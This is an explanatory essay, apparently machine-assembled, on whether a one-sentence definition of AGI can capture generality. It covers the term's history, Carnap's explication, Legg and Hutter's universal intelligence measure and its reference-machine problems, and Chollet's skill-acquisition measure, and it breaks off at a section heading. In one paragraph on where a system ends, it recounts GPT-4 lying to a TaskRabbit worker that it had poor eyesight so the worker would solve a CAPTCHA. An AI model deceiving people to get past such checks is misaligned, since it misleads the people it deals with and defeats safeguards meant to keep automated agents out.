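# Can a one-sentence definition of AGI capture generality without specifying how the system is built?

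## What a one-sentence definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose abilities extend beyond the tasks its makers built it for, but people agree on little else about the definition. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have written many one-sentence definitions, most of which describe what a system can do without specifying how it is built. Researchers disagree about whether such a sentence can capture generality, especially the ability to deal with new situations.

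In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Nobody can check either claim without first choosing a definition for the speakers.

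### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people almost anywhere in industry or the military. He added that these systems don't have to copy the brain.

The phrase spread independently of Gubrud's article. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

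The editors objected to "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil was using as the opposite of "narrow AI", because its natural opposite is "weak AI", a rude name for something like the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* recounts how most researchers turned to single practical tasks after ambitious early projects such as the General Problem Solver missed their goals. This shift led to several new labels for the original aim, including "AGI", in which "general" marked the contrast with special-purpose systems.

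Many of the people who adopted the term AGI thought that a general system differs in kind from a collection of specialized ones. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an imaginary "Kludge AI", made by joining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The same is true of most people, according to the essay, but the Kludge AI does not qualify as AGI because it could not necessarily handle more or less arbitrary problems or transfer what it learned in one domain to another.

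Generality in this sense is separate from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American*, George Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He reports that the public has lately conflated the two, so many people who say "AGI" now mean something far above the human level.

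### Three things that people call a definition

A one-sentence definition gives the reader a rough idea of its subject. Legg and Marcus Hutter's, on which much later work builds, equates intelligence with an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. William Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, accepts one-sentence definitions only for dictionaries and quick overviews, and holds that real understanding of a subject takes at least an encyclopedia article. Wang is more hopeful, because he separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how they should use it. Researchers generally treat AGI as something still to build, so its definitions are mostly proposals, and a poor match with current usage does not by itself refute them.

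A formal measure replaces the words of a definition with mathematics and assigns a value to any agent that fits its terms. Legg and Hutter made one for their sentence, and Goertzel has published a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree. Formality removes ambiguity within the system of symbols, but it does not settle how the symbols relate to the world. Wang compares this to probability theory, where the axioms are fully precise but people still argue about how to apply them.

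An operationalisation is a procedure, with tests, thresholds and conditions, that ends in a yes, a no or a score. MIRI's essay lists four in what it took to be rising order of difficulty:

- a version of the Turing test, in which a program must fool half the judges during a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images;
- the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house;
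- the robot college student test, in which it must enrol at a university and earn a degree;
- the employment test of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in which programs must be able to do economically important jobs.

More recent definitions produce a numerical score. Fortune (2026) describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% on it.

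A system can pass a test for AGI without having the generality the test was meant to detect. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Programs later beat the best human players but could do little else. Anyone who had used chess as the test for AGI would have had to declare success or admit that they had meant something broader.

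### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met a similar confusion over the word "probability". In 1950 he described a way to deal with it that he called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. He set four requirements for the replacement.

A new definition should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. It can still differ considerably, as when zoologists took whales out of the category of fish because the narrower category was more useful to them. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) applies Carnap's requirements to six definitions of intelligence and uses a deliberately silly example to show why similarity matters. If intelligence were defined as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, the definition might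 do well on the other requirements while having nothing to do with intelligence. For Wang, similarity means that a definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human being and must not depend on traits that only humans have.

The replacement should also be exact, with clear rules for its use. Chen is suspicious of definitions that rely heavily on words such as "broad" or "complex", which is a problem for AGI because breadth is central to the concept. The replacement should be fruitful too. Carnap wanted concepts that support general laws, and Wang wants a definition from which engineers can work out which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Simplicity comes last, and Carnap wanted only as much of it as "the more important requirements" permit, as quoted in *Working Definition*, a page from an online book on the theory of intelligence.

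A definition can be both simple and exact, as the 100-metre definition is. The two conflict once the definition also has to resemble what people mean by general intelligence, because that covers a great deal, and saying exactly how much takes a list of tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark. "AGI is any system that passes test T" is short and exact, but it moves those details into the description of T. If a definition omits them, each reader fills them in differently. Wang expects compromises of this sort and notes that researchers weigh the four requirements differently, but requiring one sentence decides in advance that simplicity matters most.

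Carnap found that scholars who disagreed about probability were using the word for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no wider concept covered both. The word "general" may be even more ambiguous. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and success on data not seen in training. Two definitions of AGI may therefore differ without contradicting each other.

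The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains that for Carnap a vague concept has no uniquely correct replacement, and several can coexist for different purposes. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept merely changes the subject. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from loose wording, so little is lost by replacing it. This answer works well enough within a science but less well for AGI, because a company can pass an exact test and then announce the result to the public using the old, loose word.

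### Degrees of implementation-independence

A definition is implementation-independent if whether it applies to a system depends only on what the system does, not on what is inside or around it. Wang describes any agent by three sequences: P for what it perceives, S for its internal states and A for its actions. One school of AI wants a machine to match a human in all three, which in practice means simulating the brain. A second compares only P and A, as the Turing test does. A third asks only that the machine's solutions resemble a human's on the problems that matter. Most one-sentence definitions of AGI belong to this third school and don't mention S.

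"Whatever lies inside or around it" covers several things, and a definition can be independent of some but not others. They can be ranked by how easily a definition can be independent of them, with the easiest first.

| Independence of | The verdict stays the same whatever |
|---|---|
| Material | the system consists of: chips, networked computers, living tissue |
| Architecture | its internal organisation: neural network, hand-written rules, a mixture |
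| Training history | data and experience produced the ability |
| Surrounding software | harness it runs in, meaning the software that decides what a model remembers, sees and can call on |

Hardly anyone now disputes that a definition of AGI should apply regardless of what the system is made of. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that it could be a digital computer or cultured cortical tissue.

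Whether the definition should mention architecture is a little harder to settle. Gubrud did not require a brain-like design, but he did require the brain's complexity, which is a property of the mechanism. People also sometimes judge intelligence by how a system works. Wang observes that they usually deny intelligence to a program that solves a problem by trying every possibility, even when its answers are perfect.

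Researchers who disagree about whether AGI has arrived both base their verdicts on how systems acquired their abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since language models could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet first. François Chollet makes the learning process part of his definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Applying such a definition can require records that only the developer holds, even if the definition ignores architecture.

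GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much surrounding software can matter. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system has to work out alone. The model scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A definition that attributes an ability to "the model" has to specify which score counts, or include the adapter as part of the system.

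### The open parameters of one sentence

The definition "AGI can solve problems it was not built or trained for about as well as a person" doesn't specify a material or architecture. But it does depend on the system's training history, because whether the same performance counts depends on what went into the training. It also leaves open at least five choices that affect whether a system qualifies as AGI. If each choice had only two options, the sentence would already cover 32 different definitions.

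A one-sentence definition of AGI has to settle which problems the system must be able to solve. It cannot require all of them because, as Goertzel admits, no real-world intelligence is totally general. OpenAI's charter limits them to economically valuable work, while the coffee test requires a body. The choice matters because AI systems' abilities remain uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks.

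A definition that requires a system to handle new situations has to settle what counts as new. Goertzel wrote in 2014 of situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators" (quoted in a table of published definitions in Vincenzo Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). Machine-learning researchers more often mean data absent from training. A situation can be new in one sense but not the other. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet may include a puzzle that none of its developers ever thought of, and developers may train a model on a type of puzzle while keeping back the particular examples in the test. The difference can be large for language models. Their basic training task is predicting the next word, so on a strict reading almost everything else they do is new, though much less of it is new compared with the text they were trained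 on.

The definition has to settle which person it means. According to MIRI's essay, probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, though many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. "A person" might therefore mean an average adult, a specialist in the task at hand, or an imaginary person with every specialist's skill. It also matters how long the person has had to practise, which the specimen sentence doesn't specify.

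A definition has to settle how much time and computing power the system may use, because with no limit on either, a program that tries every possibility would solve a great many unfamiliar problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, defined general intelligent action in 1976 with the proviso "within some limits of speed and complexity", and Goertzel's favourite formula mentions limited computational resources. Neither wording gives a figure. A buyer would need one to compare a machine with an employee, but a researcher interested only in whether a feat is possible might not.

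A definition of AGI has to settle where the system ends. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The boundary is harder to draw for present-day language models, which use other programs, and sometimes people, for tasks they do poorly. Calderonio recounts an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 access to a server and a browser, and the model encountered a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Prompted by the experimenters, GPT-4 contacted a worker on the errand service TaskRabbit and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Depending on where the boundary is drawn, GPT-4 can be credited with solving the puzzle or with finding someone who could.

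The same question arises when more than one model contributes to a result. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society declined to credit Astra with the proof, because one system does not necessarily have all the abilities that several systems show together.

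## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence, without mentioning how the system is built, as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To arrive at this wording, Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and kept what these had in common. The sentence defines intelligence rather than AGI, and it describes a quantity, so using it to define AGI requires adding a threshold. It is still the best case for a short, fully abstract definition, because Legg and Hutter turned it into an exact formula that applies to any agent.

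Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for measuring the intelligence of people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ scores cannot provide it because they compare a person with a population, and a population of machines changes with every advance in technology. IQ tests also assume that the test-taker is not just a bundle of special-purpose programs for IQ questions, which a machine might be. Most of all, they wanted to capture breadth. They write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

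### From the sentence to the formula

In this definition, the agent is a mathematical function that takes the whole history of what the agent has perceived and done and gives a probability for each possible next action. Nothing else is required, so the agent could be a neural network, a list of rules or a person pressing keys. The environment is a second function that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will perceive next.

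Goals were harder to formalise, because an agent may not understand language and so can't simply be told what to do. Legg and Hutter borrowed a solution from animal training. With each observation, the environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. What earns a reward depends on the environment. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent will discover this after some rounds.

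The agent's "ability to achieve" goals in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, written V. Researchers usually keep such totals finite by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but somebody has to choose the rate. "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" avoids this choice in order to give "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". It admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1.

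Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that intelligence tests already reward this principle. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

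Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of −K, so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then its expected reward in each environment μ, multiplied by the weight of that environment and added up:

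Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ

The formula is about as short as the sentence, so a short definition can still be precise. It also settles several choices that short definitions of AGI usually leave open. It covers all computable problems and does not use humans as the standard of comparison. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper about the work a system needs to reach a goal, points out that the formula lets the agent use unlimited time and computing power. Legg and Hutter deliberately set no limit, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

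Legg and Hutter also ignore what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Many people would deny that it was intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine scored highly on their measure, it could solve a huge range of problems, and they do not care how it did so.

### Which agents score well

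An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue has a high expected reward in chess, but its overall score is also very low because chess is a complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program that records which actions led to reward after which observations ranks above Deep Blue, because almost every environment contains some pattern that the program can use. Programs that remember more or plan further ahead generally score higher still. This ordering fits the ordinary idea of generality much better than a chess test does.

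AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest possible score, though no computer can run it. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. It updates the weights as observations arrive and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses.

Where people belong on the scale is less clear. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might do as well as people, since much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also found that people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in artificial environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that the environments' random structure suited algorithms. If the result held more widely,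 the definition would have trouble meeting Carnap's first requirement, that a new concept should resemble the one it replaces.

A high score does not show that an agent can handle novelty either. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that, on a version of the measure where later rewards count for less, an agent can do well by memorising AIXI's early moves. A long enough table of those moves brings its score arbitrarily close to AIXI's. The agent's makers have prepared it for everything it meets. Universal intelligence therefore measures how many environments an agent can deal with, regardless of where the ability came from. François Chollet's measure, by contrast, counts built-in knowledge against the system.

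### The price of abstraction

No program can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest with a given output, you would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and no method can always tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of a random sequence, which is one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

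To get a numerical score, researchers still have to replace the formula with something they can calculate. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, uses a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. But researchers must first choose the tasks and weights, and the formula was meant to make those choices unnecessary.

A harder problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore relative to a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and theorists often pick one without justifying the choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, notes that they are not unique and then assumes a fixed one.

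For many purposes, the choice of machine is harmless. If one machine can imitate another with the help of a translator program, descriptions on the first machine are longer by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. This is the invariance theorem. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists in the field therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove theorems that hold for every machine.

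A few bits of description length can nevertheless reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. An environment with a 1-bit description has a weight of 1/2, and one with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A takes 1 bit and B takes 3 | Score if A takes 3 bits and B takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
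| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2625 | 0.4875 |

With the first reference machine, agent 1 scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.4625 and is the more intelligent agent. With the second machine, agent 2 is well ahead, although neither agent has changed. In this example, agent 1 leads if A's description is at least one bit shorter than B's, and otherwise agent 2 leads.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as people chose among simple machines. (Michael Timothy Bennett has since extended the problem from abstract machines to physical hardware.)

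### How a reference machine can defeat the best agent

Eight years later Leike and Hutter worked out how bad an unlucky or malicious choice could be. Their argument starts from AIXI's prior, the weights AIXI gives to environments before it has seen anything. A prior is universal if it gives every computable environment a weight above zero, however small. So if one shrinks all the weights in an ordinary universal prior and gives most of the freed weight to a single environment, the result is still universal.

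They use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from the policy, the agent receives no reward ever again.
3. Give this environment nearly all the weight, for example 99%, and leave the ordinary mixture with the remaining 1%.

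AIXI then starts out 99% certain that it will forfeit all future reward if it ever departs from "do nothing". While it does nothing, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the 99%. AIXI could learn the truth only by departing from "do nothing", and it expects a reward of at most 0.01 from that, on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore does nothing for as long as it expects more than about 0.01 from doing nothing.

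The effect can be severe even in easy tasks. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each correct prediction in a sequence of zeros and ones, and the chosen policy gets only every third prediction right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does no better, so a program that guesses at random beats it.

The invariance theorem limits differences in description length but not differences in what an agent does, so it does not help here. It is enough for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's theoretical predictor, which AIXI extends to acting, has a similar prior, and a bad reference machine makes it commit only a limited number of extra mistakes. The predictor can correct itself because it observes the next symbol whatever it expected. An agent, however, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look bad enough, the agent never tries it and never gets the evidence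 that would correct the prior.

The trouble can arise even when the two machines are not very far apart by the usual standard, which is how many extra bits one needs to imitate the other. With the threshold at 0.01, Leike and Hutter's formula gives at most seven extra bits for the dogmatic machine to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction takes more bits, and how many more depends on the complexity of the chosen policy.

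An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect under the prior of whatever machine the measure uses, so the same construction works against the measure. Leike and Hutter prove three results:

- If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure has an ordinary one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI has an ordinary prior, somebody can rig the measure against it. They find out AIXI's first action and put nearly all the weight on an environment where that action forfeits all reward and any other first action earns the maximum for ever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that opens differently scores close to 1.
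- For any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way and averages over the results, so the agent's choices make no difference. They conclude that the intelligence score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

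These proofs show that bad machines exist, though no researcher would choose one on purpose. They rule out any general proof that the choice of machine is harmless, so anyone who uses the measure has to defend a particular machine. They do not show that two sensible machines would disagree much about real systems. The one-sentence definition doesn't help with the choice, because every rigged measure still covers all computable environments and so meets the definition's requirement of a wide range.

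### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is to exclude unnatural machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a starting point. He assumed that the probability of one machine simulating another depends on the length of the translator program, and looked for a distribution over machines that would remain stable, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short programs to translate to and from an agreed reference machine, but Leike and Hutter note that somebody must first choose that reference machine.

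Later attempts have not removed the difficulty. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag and Hutter start from one reference machine and construct better ones, on which useful programs are short. They still need a first machine and a standard of usefulness. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer, that any class of machines well suited to prediction must not assign arbitrary weights to machines. This condition narrows the choice of machine but does not settle it.

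In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) looks instead for a standard of success that needs no prior. The only useful one he finds is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment the agent's prospects eventually approach the best available from the position it has reached. Some agents meet this standard, though AIXI does not. But performance over any finite number of steps doesn't affect the result, so an agent could waste a million years and still qualify. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap also qualifies, because no action there is better than any other. The standard is also pass-or-fail, so it cannot rank two agents that both meet it.

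### A test on one machine

Legg and Veness took a more practical approach by choosing a fairly natural machine, approximating the measure on it and checking whether the results made sense. Their machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. To pick an environment, they generate a program at random, one symbol after another, until it is complete. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, in the proportion the formula requires, so they don't have to calculate K. They discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in one turn. An agent's score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over thousands of sampled environments.

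In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. The random agent scored zero. A program that tracks only the average reward of each action scored higher, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, scored higher still. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, came first. The results hardly changed when the researchers varied the size of the machine's memory tape, the order of its outputs or the time limit. The length of the episodes did matter, because MC-AIXI learns slowly and did not come first in shorter ones.

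The experiment shows that the measure can give sensible results on at least one reference machine, with agents that differ greatly in power. It does not show whether two natural machines would give similar results for agents of similar ability. Legg and Veness say they tried only one, and they call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. They also explain that a machine based on the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one based on Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

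They expect very powerful agents to score highly on any machine if they can first train on samples from it. The choice of machine would then matter less, but the test would contain less that was new to the agent.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares two agents without numerical weights. He treats each environment as a voter that chooses the agent earning more reward in it, regardless of the margin. He defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

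He then needs a rule for deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, any rule that satisfies two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. In the example with environments A and B, either A alone or B alone would have to decide which agent was more intelligent. With infinitely many voters, a rule called a free ultrafilter avoids this. For every set of environments, it consistently determines whether that set or all the remaining environments would win, without making any environment a dictator.

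Under a given free ultrafilter, any two agents can be compared, and if one beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. But there are many free ultrafilters, and an agent that wins under one may lose under another, so the choice of ultrafilter replaces the choice of reference machine. This choice is also harder to make, because logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete example of a free ultrafilter.

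Alexander does not regard this as a failure, because he thinks arbitrary choices should be explicit parameters rather than hidden in a definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes another one-line formula, similarly defends its dependence on a domain on the grounds that intelligence always concerns some domain of inputs and outputs. This position is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but it is less useful to people who want to know whether a system is an AGI, since they must first agree on the parameter before they can agree on the answer.

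### Why simple environments should count for more

Alexander also objects that an agent's universal intelligence score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions based on incomplete data, question the reason for this preference in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor to justify favoring simple ones.

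They argue that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently. They also see no good reason to think that an environment or a hypothesis is more probable because it is simple. Simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as when particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies. Machine-learning researchers have good arguments for simple models, but these concern how much computation the models need and how well their predictions carry over to new data, and do not imply that the world itself is simple.

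The charge of vagueness is only partly fair to Legg and Hutter, because K is exact once someone fixes the reference machine. The other charge is harder to answer. Weights over an infinite list of environments must shrink towards zero, so some environments have to count for more than others, but that does not explain why the simple ones should count most.

Dominitz and Manski observe that the formula has the form of Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker averages over possible states of the world using subjective probabilities. Decision theory also lets a decision-maker choose without probabilities, by comparing the options' worst cases (maximin) or how far each option could fall short of the best available result (minimax regret).

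Neither criterion can rank agents across all computable environments. Some environments give no reward to any agent, so every agent has the same worst case. And for any agent, there is an environment that gives a reward only after a long series of actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's greatest possible shortfall is nearly the whole reward. Leike and Hutter prove a related result: no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. The no-free-lunch theorems similarly show that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. An agent that does nothing therefore ranks below AIXI only because of how the environments are weighted, and the phrase "a wide range of environments" does not specify those weights.

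## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter's measure counts only results, so an agent that looks up AIXI's moves in a long enough table scores almost as well as AIXI. Other researchers define intelligence by how a system arrives at its results. They consider a system general if it can deal with something new, and no list of skills, however long, proves that it can.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's sentence. "Achieving goals" refers to skill, while "a wide range of environments" suggests tasks that the agent may first have to learn. AI researchers have long stressed one or the other. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet sides with John McCarthy, who, as a later researcher paraphrased him, wanted machines to do "tasks they have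 never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the abilities needed to learn it are useful for many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because an engineer can work out how to solve a problem and write the solution as a program. The program can then solve the problem without being intelligent.

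Developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge of this kind, which Chollet calls priors, or through training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough examples, it could master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. Adding examples makes it play better but does not make it any better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

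His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In 2019 Chollet thought that all deep-learning systems resembled the lookup program in this respect, though he allowed that later methods might do better, and they have. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit models that reason step by step with some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. They say that this ability, unlike people's, still depends on how well the training data cover the subject.

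### How new, and new to whom

Chollet distinguishes four grades of generalisation, meaning the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones.

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty for the system or its makers | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a familiar task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
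| Broad | Unforeseen situations within a wide field of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

Chollet uses "generality" for extreme generalisation across the tasks that make up human life. He asks for no more than this because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore rejects a single scale for all possible agents and holds that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks.

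The grades do not specify whether a situation must be new only to the system or also to its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has never processed a photograph, so even those thousand are new to it. Chollet calls success on situations new to the system "system-centric generalisation". "Developer-aware generalisation" requires the situations to be new to the developer as well, so success on the thousand photographs would not count.

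The second, developer-aware standard is the one that matters for AGI, because without it developers could do the thinking themselves. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. According to Chollet, Evans had really solved the puzzles, and the program only recorded how. Chollet points out that using this standard amounts to counting the developer as part of the system. People meet an equivalent standard, since they cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced during human evolution.

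### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence in one sentence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces by training on a task. The skill program then has to handle the test situations alone. When a neural network learns a game, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program.

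The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum covers every course of training, C, that brings the system up to the required skill. The terms are as follows:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks that count. Each has a required level of skill, θ, and a value, ω, for reaching it. Chollet says openly that these values are subjective.
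- **p(C)** is the probability of a particular course of training. Unsuccessful courses add nothing to the sum, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.
- **Priors, P,** are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience, E,** is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the same solution. If a slow learner fails to absorb a piece of information, it counts again the next time.
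- **Generalisation difficulty, GD,** is the share of the solution still missing after one combines the initial system with the shortest program that handles all the training situations perfectly. (Chollet's wording calls it the share that these "explain", but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest program that fits the training data can therefore leave out information needed for the test, and the more it leaves out, the more difficult the task is in Chollet's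 sense.

All these shares are based on the lengths of shortest programs, so the formula has the same drawbacks as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and its value depends on a reference machine.

### Equal skill from unequal experience

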